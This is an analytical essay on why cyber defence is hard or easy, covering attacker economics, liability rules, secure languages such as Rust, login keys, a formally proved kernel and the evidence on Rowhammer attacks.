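Whether Stuxnet was a bargain depends on which figures you use. Langner's figures imply that the attackers paid about $400,000 for each month of delay. If the whole $300 million went on Stuxnet and bought three months, the price was $100 million a month, 240 times as much. I trust Slayton's later assessment of the delay more than Langner's early forecast, but the cost is still uncertain by a factor of thirty.

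Slayton's comparison has another problem, which better accounting would not fix. Iran's costs were low partly because it had done so little to defend itself. As Lindsay points out, the staff at Natanz relied on default passwords and had not patched some publicly known flaws that Stuxnet used. Low spending on a defence that failed doesn't show that effective defence is cheap. The more useful figure would be what Iran would have had to spend to stop the attack, but nobody knows it, because Stuxnet also used zero-days that no patch could have blocked. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, considers Stuxnet probably an outlier and thinks that whether such operations achieve their aims matters more than what they cost.

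The evidence about secrecy is firmer. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner estimated that well over half of the worm's development cost went into hiding the attack, mainly by making the damage look like unreliable equipment. Lindsay points out that the worm did little to each machine. It reduced the plant's efficiency when it might have wrecked the plant, which suggests that the planners feared being caught even by Natanz's careless defenders.

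### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, based a general theory on this need for secrecy. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, he writes that an attacker has to find suitable vulnerabilities in a system that somebody else designed, exploit them and gain control without being detected, and keep that control until it produces the intended effect. Discovery at any point usually means failure. As he explained in a summary for Lawfare, the victim can revoke the stolen passwords, patch the flaw and delete the malicious program, whereas an army whose plans leak can still fight.

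The need to stay hidden limits an attacker's speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity is how many targets the attack harms and how badly it harms each one. Control is how much power the attackers have over the system they have entered and over the effects of the attack. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, more of one tends to mean less of the other two. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Attackers who want to hit more machines run a greater risk that an owner will notice. Attackers who want precise effects have to prepare for months and keep the operation small.

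Stuxnet was slow and precise, but its makers still lost control of it. It spread well beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it in June 2010. The Morris worm of 1988 spread quickly, and its author lost control of it too. He meant it as a harmless way of mapping the network, but it brought much of the early internet to a halt.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine. He chose Ukraine because it should have been a hard case for the theory, with a leading cyber power attacking a much weaker neighbour for years. He found that the operations contributed little to Russia's goals. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, he predicted that such attacks would continue to have only modest strategic value.

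Healey (2022) objected that the assessment ignored several other factors, so the trade-offs did not justify such a low opinion of cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that states can use these operations in many settings, but that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A later article in War on the Rocks questions how much of the slowness is unavoidable. It attributes US Cyber Command's long preparations to patient habits inherited from an intelligence agency, and argues that the technology itself would allow operations within hours. If that is right, a better-run attacker could gain speed without giving up anything else. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for this, but it also means that the theory cannot be used to predict how good a well-run attacker might become.

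Maschmeyer writes about disruption and sabotage, not spying. A spy who copies files has no physical effect to control. An extortionist needs secrecy only until the files are locked, and then contacts the victim to demand payment. The trade-off is a good reason to doubt predictions of crippling surprise attacks by one state on another, but a much weaker reason for a hospital to feel safe from criminals.

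### Attacks have to pay

Most criminals have to make a living from their attacks, which is a simpler constraint than secrecy. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out the consequences in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014). Textbooks usually start with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who will keep trying until something works, so Alice has to block every attack. But the internet had two billion users at the time. Even if there had been two million attackers, which would have made them about a third as common as software developers, there would have been a thousand users for each one. Most people therefore cannot have an attacker dedicated to them, which is why so many ignore security advice without regularly coming to harm.

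For an attacker who wants money, the average gain G from an attack has to exceed its cost C:

E(G) − C > 0.

An attack is profitable only if the average gain per attempt, counting failures, exceeds the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Suppose that a scam takes $10 worth of work per person and earns $2,000 from one person in a thousand. It would work on a thousand people in a city of a million, but the scammer would gain an average of $2 per attempt and so lose $8. The scam isn't worth running, so those thousand people aren't targeted.

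Attackers can escape this arithmetic by automating. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam or a worm. Such attacks reach everybody, so everybody has to defend against them. They are also conspicuous, which alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. Only a minority of attack types are scalable. Guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog, for example, may well work, but the attacker has to research each victim separately.

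An attacker who cannot automate has to pick targets well, and this is harder than it sounds. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, in the sense that they would fall for the scam and the attacker could collect the money, and that one attempt in 20 must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else:

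(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500.

For comparison, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it, after decades of research and millions of examples. The problem gets worse as good targets become rarer. A sign that makes an attacker 90 per cent sure of a target when one person in 100 is worth attacking makes the same attacker less than 1 per cent sure when the figure is one in 100,000. (Herley gives 0.09 per cent, but he used an approximation that breaks down at high probabilities, and the exact answer is about 0.9.)

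Defenders can exploit this weakness by adding decoys, without fixing any flaws. If banks plant nine convincing fake accounts for every real account worth robbing, the attacker who breaks even at one success in 20 attempts will need 29 attempts for each success using the same methods, and will go out of business.

After breaking in, a thief still has to turn the access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules therefore limits the business more than the supply of passwords does, and stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Criminals could buy access to a thousand infected computers for $100 to $180.

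Not everybody has this protection. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, observes that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs wealth to be both visible and concentrated in few hands. A bank or a well-known company meets both conditions. It can expect an attacker like Mallory to target it specifically, so the textbook model is about right for it.

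The protection also depends on the price of skilled labour. In the invented city above, cutting the cost of an attempt from ten dollars to one would turn a loss of eight dollars into a profit of one, and scammers would start contacting the thousand people. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI to have this effect on companies. They argue that a shortage of trained attackers, many of whom could earn a comfortable and legal living as programmers, has limited attacks so far, and that badly defended firms were always plentiful. In one British government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. But Grossman, in *The Sutton effect*, a report from a workshop on the economics of security, notes that the lower levels of cybercrime have long been heavily automated, which leaves less labour there for AI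 to save.

### Most flaws go unused

Attackers choose which flaws to exploit, much as they choose which people to target. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) distinguishes tailored attacks, which an attacker prepares for a particular target, from commodified attacks, which use existing tools. Commodified attacks are far more common, and the vast majority of them exploit a small fraction of the thousands of known vulnerabilities. A criminal with one reliable exploit for a popular program has little reason to develop another.

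The most recent count is in VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the firm found the first evidence of real attacks on 495 vulnerabilities, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published in that period, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The rate was about the same for flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, with 14 of 1,061 exploited, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Xavier Mertens gives a higher overall figure, about 5 to 7 per cent, in a diary entry for the training organisation SANS (2026).

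The 1.4 per cent is easy to misread because it compares flaws that attackers started using in those six months, many of them old, with flaws published in the same period. Of the 884 vulnerabilities added to the firm's list in 2025, fewer than half had identifiers from that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). When researchers publish more flaws, the percentage falls even if attackers change nothing. It also counts flaws rather than victims, so it would stay the same if AI let criminals use the same 495 flaws against ten times as many companies, as Murphy and Stone fear. Flaws are left out if nobody noticed the attacks that used them.

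Still, attackers are known to use only a small fraction of the flaws they could. In 2025 people wrote exploits for 10,480 of that year's flaws, although some of the code was AI-generated and did not work. Attackers are known to have used about 420 of that year's flaws, or one for every 25 with an exploit. An owner who knew in advance which flaws attackers would choose could ignore nearly all the others.

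The average flaw is nearly harmless, but owners do not know in advance which few attackers will use, and they often have no time to find out. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers were using 29 per cent of the exploited flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6 per cent the year before.

### Why flawed systems mostly work

*What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, describes cryptocurrency, ordinary computers and nuclear weapons as hideously insecure, but observes that they all "basically work fine". People type their card numbers into websites they have never visited and receive what they ordered. Clever criminals have a strong incentive to stop this from working, and the post asks what general law prevents them.

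The replies described several mechanisms. Banks detect and block suspicious payments, and reverse many of those they miss. Important systems tend not to run the programs that automated attacks target, so a server's log can record constant attempts and no break-ins. Careful owners of cryptocurrency keep it in "cold storage", on devices not connected to the internet. Many people avoid the dangerous parts of the internet. One commenter added that many bugs, including famous ones such as Rowhammer, do not make useful exploits in practice.

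The author called these "just so" stories, one for each case, and objected that trial and error could not be the whole explanation, since nobody gets a second chance after sending cryptocurrency to the wrong address. The commenter tailcalled replied that there might be no single law, and that collecting such stories from many fields would teach more than looking for one. For crime, at least, Herley's inequality provides much of the explanation the author wanted. Fraud detection, reversible payments and avoidance all reduce the average gain or raise the cost, and none of them has to be perfect to make an attack unprofitable. Restraint in using nuclear weapons needs a different explanation, because it doesn't come from a lack of profit.

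Other commenters doubted that things were fine to begin with. Many people have lost their savings to cryptocurrency scams, and one commenter estimated that fraudsters stole about a hundred billion dollars in pandemic relief money. A system can work for nearly all its users and still lose that much.

Cryptocurrency has also weakened one of the main limits on crime, the difficulty of collecting the money. When a gang locks a company's files and demands a ransom in cryptocurrency, the victim pays the gang directly, no bank can reverse the payment, and the gang needs no mules. Herley's paper, written in the early 2010s, listed ransomware as just one of several poor strategies. According to VulnCheck, more than half of 2025's ransomware-linked vulnerabilities were first discovered because somebody was already exploiting them as zero-days. Spies never depended on mules either, and SolarWinds' customers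 could not take back what the intruders had read in the way that a bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer.

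## Is defence hard in itself, or do those who could defend lack a reason to?

When a fraudulent payment cannot be reversed, either the bank or the customer bears the loss, and whoever bears it has much more reason to prevent the next fraud. Ross Anderson, whose arithmetic about Paddy and Brian made defence look almost hopeless, also thought that bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty did. If he was right, some of the attacker's advantage comes from defenders' neglect, and defenders who have a reason to act should do much better than those who don't.

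### Phantom withdrawals

Anderson's main evidence came from cash machines. By the early 1990s customers in several countries were complaining about "phantom withdrawals", withdrawals on their statements that they had not made. In the United States, Dorothy Judd had sued Citibank over some and won. The judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could ever prove otherwise. After that, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong.

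Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* that American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though the American banks bore the losses. British banks bought security modules, each roughly a computer in a safe, to handle customers' PINs without exposing them to the banks' own programmers. Most American banks handled PINs in ordinary software. They still suffered much less fraud, according to Anderson, because they spent their money more effectively. In New York and Los Angeles, for example, they put cameras on cash machines to settle disputes. Anderson concluded that the British banks wanted their modules mainly so that they could point to them in court.

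Anderson could not at first explain why the banks with less to lose spent more on security. He recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that in 2000 the economist Hal Varian suggested the cause was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. British banks dismissed complaints, so they learned nothing from them. When a bank employee stole a card and its PIN, the withdrawals usually took place near the victim's home. According to *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, English banks treated this as proof that the customer had been careless, arguing that a computer fault would have scattered the withdrawals around the country. Dishonest employees could therefore expect to get away with the theft.

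A British policeman came home from holiday, found six withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not remember making, and complained to his bank, which had him prosecuted for attempted deception. Evidence at the trial showed that the bank had no security management, changed its live software as often as twice a week, and had not investigated any of 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court still convicted him, though he later won an appeal.

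British bankers said that automatic refunds would bring an avalanche of false claims. In America, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year.

The comparison is persuasive about the direction of the effect but not its size. Anderson was advising customers suing the banks, and nobody had reliable totals for British fraud. A minister said in June 1992 that errors affected at most two withdrawals in three million. Pressure from the lawsuit raised the official figure in steps to one in 34,000, while Anderson guessed one in 10,000. At Anderson's rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of a wrong withdrawal.

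### Moving the loss to the banks

Tyler Moore, who had worked with Anderson, looked for the same pattern in modern crime. *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* divides the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023 by who usually bears them. Losses borne by banks and other intermediaries, such as those from card fraud, came to $628 million. Moore puts the losses borne by victims, such as those from fake invoices and investment scams, at $11.5 billion. (The categories he lists add up to only $9.7 billion, but that is still 15 times the intermediaries' losses.) Between 2021 and 2023, the intermediaries' losses fell by almost a third, while the victims' losses rose by about 70 per cent.

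These figures fit Anderson's explanation, but they also fit others. A customer whose bank has already refunded her has little reason to contact the FBI. Banks may also have accepted liability for the kinds of fraud they could already control. Nearly half of the $9.7 billion came from investment scams. Victims of these scams send the money themselves, so a bank may find them harder to recognise than the use of a stolen card.

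A better test is to change who pays for the same kind of fraud, as Britain did in October 2024. Banks there must now refund most people tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gave the receiving bank a new reason to close money mules' accounts.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the first year under the rule with 2023. The value of these scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, while banks' costs for prevention and administration rose by between £44 million and £56 million. The banks with the worst records improved most. The regulator also saw no evidence that refunds had made customers significantly more careless, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

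The regulator commissioned this evaluation of its own policy. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Banks with unusually bad figures one year also tend to improve the next, even without a rule change. Some criminals may have switched to payments the rule does not cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Even if the rule caused the whole improvement, nearly four-fifths of the losses remained. Incentives evidently matter, but changing them did not make this kind of fraud easy to stop, at least within a year.

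### Why insecure products sell

A bank that has to refund its customers loses money when its security fails, but software makers often lose nothing when their products are insecure. *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* observes that Microsoft sells its software "as-is", so customers accept "all faults", including security vulnerabilities.

Makers also have a strong reason to hurry. A program such as an operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because other companies then write applications for it. Once customers have bought those applications and learned to use them, switching to a rival is expensive. The first product to become popular can therefore take most of the market. Anderson thought this made it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

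Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $1 billion. If one of them launches now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but if it first spends six months on security, its chance falls to 30 per cent. The delay therefore costs it $400 million on average. If it doesn't wait, the flaws it would have removed will cost it $20 million and its customers $500 million. The customers would be much better off if it waited, but the company would give up $400 million to save $20 million.

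Security can also discourage the other companies whose help a new platform needs. Windows NT had controls over what each program could do, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Microsoft needed application developers more than it needed security. Anderson and Moore add in *The Economics of Information Security* that once a company has captured its market, it tends to add too much security, to lock its customers in.

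Computer owners have a similar problem. In 2000 attackers used large numbers of hijacked machines to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian pointed out that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Most of the harm from an insecure machine falls on others, as it does with a polluting car. Varian wanted the networks that carried the traffic to pay, because they could press their users to act or supply the protection themselves.

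Spam shows how large the cost to others can be. In 2010 the Rustock botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion that year. If Rustock accounted for a third of that, each dollar it earned cost everyone else almost a hundred. Anderson concluded that governments should put more effort into arresting the few gangs responsible. But Britain gave the police only £20 million of the extra £650 million it set aside for cybersecurity from 2011 to 2015.

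Customers who do want security often cannot recognise it. Anderson illustrated this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left. When buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000, and nobody can sell a good car even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for one.

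Software buyers cannot tell how secure a product is, and often the maker does not know either. A company that spends an extra million dollars on security cannot prove to its customers that the product is more secure, so it cannot charge them more.

Independent certificates should solve this, but they have their own incentive problems. Under an early American scheme, the government itself tested the products it was going to rely on. European countries later let makers choose and pay the tester, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient one. About 3 per cent of all websites were malicious, compared with 8 per cent of those certified by one large company, because dishonest sites had more need of a certificate.

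Halvar Flake, a security researcher then at Google, described the same problem among corporate buyers. According to Dark Reading (2017), he said that much security technology exists mainly to protect the head of security. A buyer who chose a reasonable-looking product is not to blame if it fails to stop an attack.

One remedy is to make software companies pay for the harm their flaws cause, but they may be unable to insure against it because a single flaw can hit millions of customers on the same day. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn at once. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it liable. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, notes that most American proposals concentrate on how careful a developer must be, and asks what happens after a court finds the developer liable. Much of the internet also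 runs on free software, whose volunteer authors could not pay damages.

### A safer language for Android

This explains why most products are less secure than they could be. The best evidence of how secure they could be comes from organisations that had both the money and a reason to try. They succeeded in ways similar to those Anderson considered for Brian, the defender in his example, by removing a whole class of bugs at once or shrinking the part of the system that mattered.

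Google has tried to remove a class of bugs from Android, its phone system. In the older languages C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of which memory the program may use, and mistakes lead to flaws like the one in NGINX. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler that rejects most programs with such mistakes. From 2019 Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust and other safe languages rather than rewriting Android, and expected the old code to improve as people found its remaining flaws.

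Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also reports that Google had found one memory-safety vulnerability in Android's approximately five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++.

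That comparison makes Rust look somewhat safer than it is, because the Rust code is newer and flaws can take years to surface. But even if people had found only one in 20 of the Rust flaws, the Rust code would still have only four per million lines, 250 times fewer than the code in older languages. According to The Hacker News (2025), the one known flaw could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, but a separate protection in Android's memory system made this impossible.

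Surprisingly, Google's programmers spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing changes written in Rust than those in C++, and had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, often by the same people, though they may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it. The figures leave out what Google spent on training its staff and making Rust work with the rest of Android. Still, a company that can afford to switch to Rust may get some of its money back through faster work.

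Rust does not prevent other kinds of mistake, such as a program checking the wrong person's permissions. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows some risky operations, and Android still contains a great deal of C and C++. Google's monthly update in November 2026 fixed over 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds, including one that could have let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Google has nearly stopped adding one dangerous class of flaw to its new code, but it has not made Android as a whole hard to attack.

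### Login keys and a proven kernel

Phishing has a similarly complete remedy. A criminal sends an employee to a fake login page, where the employee types a password and perhaps a code from a text message, and the criminal quickly enters both on the real site. With a login key, which may be a small device or a feature of a phone, the employee has no secret to give away. The device or phone holds a different cryptographic key for each website and uses it to sign a fresh challenge at every login. The browser includes the site's address in what is signed. A fake site has the wrong address, so the criminal gets nothing the real site would accept, however convincing the page looks.

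Google began requiring its employees to use these keys in early 2017, and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. In a 2019 study of its users' accounts, codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of mass phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones, while login keys stopped all attacks of both kinds.

A natural experiment followed in 2022, when one group of criminals sent fake login pages to staff at many technology companies. Employees at Twilio, which runs messaging services, typed in their passwords, and the criminals got in. Three employees at Cloudflare, which protects websites, did the same, but the company also required login keys, and the criminals got no further.

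A basic security key cost about $20 at the time, and most new phones and laptops now have the function built in. The larger cost is in replacing old software that accepts only passwords and helping people who lose their keys. Attackers can also get around a key by stealing the small file that keeps a user logged in, or by persuading a help desk to reset the account. The keys also don't help with passwords that one program uses to log in to another. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies got into real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

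The most ambitious of these defences is the one Schell wanted in 1979, a small kernel with a mathematical proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. They specified precisely what the kernel should do, and a computer checked every step of their proof that the code does exactly that. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof found another 144.

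The proof rules out whole classes of flaws in the kernel, including the memory errors that Rust prevents, as long as its assumptions hold. The Pentagon's research agency later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave a red team control of one of the programs on board. The team could not reach the rest of the system from there, though this would be weak evidence of security without the proof.

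Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went on tools and methods that others could reuse, and the other 11 went on the proof for the kernel's 8,700 lines. At that rate, a proof for Android's five million lines of Rust would take more than 6,000 person-years, and large programs are usually harder to prove per line. The original proof also assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly, and it did not cover leaks of secrets through how long an operation takes. In 2018 researchers showed that most modern processors leak secrets in that way. Even a perfect kernel, which can keep programs apart, cannot stop a badly written payroll program from showing one employee another's salary.

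### Defence as a political problem

Google and the Pentagon have money, skilled staff and the power to give orders. Most organisations have much less of all three, and a defence does not help them if they cannot organise it. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated a maxim Flake is known for: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." Flake's original claim, in the summary of his 2017 Black Hat Asia talk *Why We Are Not Building a Defendable Internet*, was slightly weaker. He called *most* defensive problems "political and organisational".

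Chismon's explanation, as Martin reports it, is that attackers can tell whether an exploit worked, while defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. Defenders also have to work on systems that people are using. If an exploit fails, the attacker can usually try again, but a patch that cuts off remote access stops the whole company from working. Somebody has to weigh that risk and answer for it. The company's directors may see little difference between an attack that shuts down their computers and a mistaken repair that does the same, except that they can reprimand the person who made the repair.

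Rewards inside companies also favour attackers. Flake observed that companies praise and promote employees for adding features, each of which gives attackers more code to search, but hardly ever promote anyone for deleting code. He criticised security managers for the "defeatist attitude" that there will always be many bugs whatever they do, and recommended paying people to remove code.

Money does not guarantee good organisation either. One bank in Anderson's study had bought proper security modules, but they did not work with its terminals, and its rule was to buy only IBM ones. The managers used a laptop lent by a contractor to create a secret key that the bank shared with Visa, and nobody realised that the laptop was recording everything. The contractor, who said he did it only for fun, later used the recording to work out the key that protected customers' PINs.

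Small organisations have a simpler problem, because much of the cost of security does not shrink with the organisation. If a competent specialist costs $150,000 a year, that is $15 per employee at a company with 10,000 staff and $15,000 per employee at a company with ten. The small company may be right not to hire one, since few attackers will single it out. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Chismon's agency, told Computer Weekly that companies generally try to behave rationally. But a sensible decision by each company can still leave thousands of them open to any attack that criminals can automate.

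Making such a company liable would give it a stronger reason to defend itself but not the means. Liability helps most when it falls on somebody who can act on it. Moore argues that this is usually the bank or the platform, which sees thousands of similar attacks while each victim sees one. Suppliers can likewise build defences that their customers could not. Ten employees at a dental practice could never have rewritten Android's memory handling, but they benefit from Google's work as soon as they buy new phones. They can also log in with keys if their software supplier supports it. A speaker returning to Flake's theme in *Our Kryptonite* (Black Hat Europe, 2022) asked whether security would become a walled garden for those who could afford it. Defences that suppliers build into ordinary products need not be restricted in this way.

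Old equipment is a harder case. A hospital may expect a scanner to last 15 years, although the maker of its operating system stops issuing patches after ten. The hospital often cannot change the software without losing the scanner manufacturer's support, and the manufacturer would rather sell a new scanner. The hospital can put the machine on a separate network, which protects it if somebody sets this up properly and checks that the machine stays separate. Otherwise the flaws remain until the hospital can afford a replacement, even though engineers have known for years how to fix them.

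## Do specialists gain by saying that defence is hard?

Most of what the public hears about insecure hospitals, phones and banks comes from people who make a living from computer security. In a 2023 LessWrong essay, *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the pseudonymous writer lc argued that these people give their own warnings more credit than they deserve. lc was writing for people who worry about advanced AI, but took the evidence from computer security. The essay gives four reasons for this bias, none of which requires anyone to lie.

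### Why alarm prevails

People remember the warnings that come true and forget the others. Nobody notices when a large company gets through the year without a ransomware attack. A specialist who rightly dismisses a danger seems afterwards to have said something obvious, while one who raises a false alarm can expect everyone to forget it within three years. Specialists therefore gain by warning about everything. Suppose 100 kinds of attack are conceivable and ten will turn out to matter. One specialist warns about all 100, while another warns only about the ten that look most dangerous and is right about six. The second specialist's warnings were right 60 per cent of the time and the first's only 10 per cent, but an audience that remembers only the successes will credit the first with ten and the second with six.

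Predictions of disaster also make security researchers seem more important and raise the salaries they can expect, much as exaggerated estimates of the Russian army's strength help American arms makers. If a researcher shows that an attack would never work in practice, nobody gets a budget to stop it and journalists have no story.

The field also attracts people who already think that insecurity is a serious problem for society and that they can help solve it. They are inclined to believe a speaker who says that security is bad.

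lc thinks the worst problem is that unskilled attackers misjudge defenders. It is easy to describe an attack that an ordinary programmer will believe in, and beginners are often shocked by how many of their attacks "almost" work. According to lc, this is not bad luck. Somebody competent on the other side thought of the attack first and blocked it. lc compares these beginners to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning threats that are not on the board.

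Memory, money and recruitment affect what people believe about attacks, but whether an announced attack would fail depends on the machines, and somebody can check it. lc adds that the mistake also happens in reverse, since unskilled defenders are just as bad at imagining attackers. This fits Gaynor's warning that developers overestimate their own mitigations.

Exaggerating a threat is also different from saying that defence is hard. A company that sells firewalls wants its customers to believe both that the threat is serious and that a firewall will stop it. Customers who thought every defence fails would stop buying. Belief in the attacker's advantage mainly benefits people who clean up after break-ins, and security managers, whom nobody can blame for a breach that everyone considers inevitable.

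### Eleven years of Rowhammer

lc's example of an overblown danger is Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory. Telling people that such attacks are "completely inexploitable in practice", lc writes, is no fun for anyone. Most discoveries of this kind supposedly fail because of small details that careful engineers at Amazon's cloud business chose on purpose.

Main memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading some rows can drain charge from neighbouring rows until bits there flip. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to access. Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, was one of the two people who first turned this into a working attack, in 2015. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of the results up to 2025, and the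 table adds the main ones since.

| Year | What researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Flipped bits in 110 of 129 memory modules, using laboratory equipment |
| 2015 | Full control of a computer from an ordinary program; flipped bits in 15 of 29 laptops |
| 2020 | Flipped bits in 13 of 42 modules of DDR4, a newer memory with built-in protection |
| 2022 | Flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules tested |
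| 2025 | Full control of a computer with DDR5, the next generation of memory; a complete attack on DDR4 servers with error correction; first flipped bits in a graphics card's memory |
| 2026 | Full control of a computer through its graphics card, later even with error correction switched on |

The DDR5 attack, Phoenix, worked on all 15 devices its inventors tried, all made by SK Hynix, and took over a computer in less than two minutes, according to SecurityWeek. The attacks on graphics cards followed quickly. The Hacker News (2026) reported three in April, and in August its article *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) described one that defeats error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair mistakes. Memory has also become easier to corrupt. In 2014 an attacker had to open a row about 139,000 times to flip the first bit, but by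 2025 about 7,000 times could be enough, according to *Memory Band-Aid* (Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2026).

Yet nobody has identified a victim. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) reported no known case outside academia. A Russian-language report, *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026), still found no confirmed attack at the end of October 2026. lc was wrong to suggest that Rowhammer cannot be exploited, but right that eleven years of alarming demonstrations have had no known consequences except for the people who had to defend against such attacks.

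One reason may be that the attack works on fewer machines than the early results suggested. For the FLIPPYRAM study, Heckel and colleagues handed out thousands of USB sticks with automatic tests and received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped in 12.5 per cent of the tests, whereas earlier studies had found flaws in 18 to 100 per cent of the modules or machines they tried. The rate was 27 per cent for DDR3, the oldest memory in common use, and 9 per cent for DDR4. None of the 83 tests on DDR5 machines flipped a bit, but the team had not included the only tool then known to work on DDR5.

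The team considered 12.5 per cent enough to interest criminals and thought that better tools might raise it to between 20 and 40 per cent. But to break in, an attacker has to flip a bit that matters. The tools that worked well on DDR4 also needed a memory setting that is usually available only with administrator's powers, which are often what the attacker is trying to get. The share of computers that a criminal could take over this way in 2025 was probably well below 12.5 per cent.

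Attackers also have easier options than Rowhammer. Most Rowhammer attacks start with a program that is already running on the target machine and give it an administrator's powers. OpenAI's model cheaply found hundreds of flaws in Linux that also let a program gain those powers. A Linux flaw usually works on any machine with the same version and settings, while a Rowhammer attack also depends on the memory chips and the processor. By Herley's reasoning, criminals have little reason to use Rowhammer.

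Rowhammer should be more attractive to attackers in the cloud, where strangers rent parts of the same computer and one customer might corrupt another's data. lc credits the engineers with stopping it there, but the evidence is mixed. Cojocar, Kim and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked at Microsoft, wrote in *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* that cloud companies were worried and had no systematic way to test whether their servers were vulnerable. Without such a test, the engineers could not have knowingly designed the flaw away. But nobody had demonstrated an attack on a server with DDR4 error-correcting memory until Yarom, Genkin and colleagues did so in *ECC.fail* (2025), two years after lc's essay. lc's scepticism about servers of that kind was therefore fair when the essay appeared.

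Reassurances have also proved wrong. Nvidia had told customers for a year that error correction would protect its graphics cards against Rowhammer before researchers defeated that protection, as Amir (2026) pointed out in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*.

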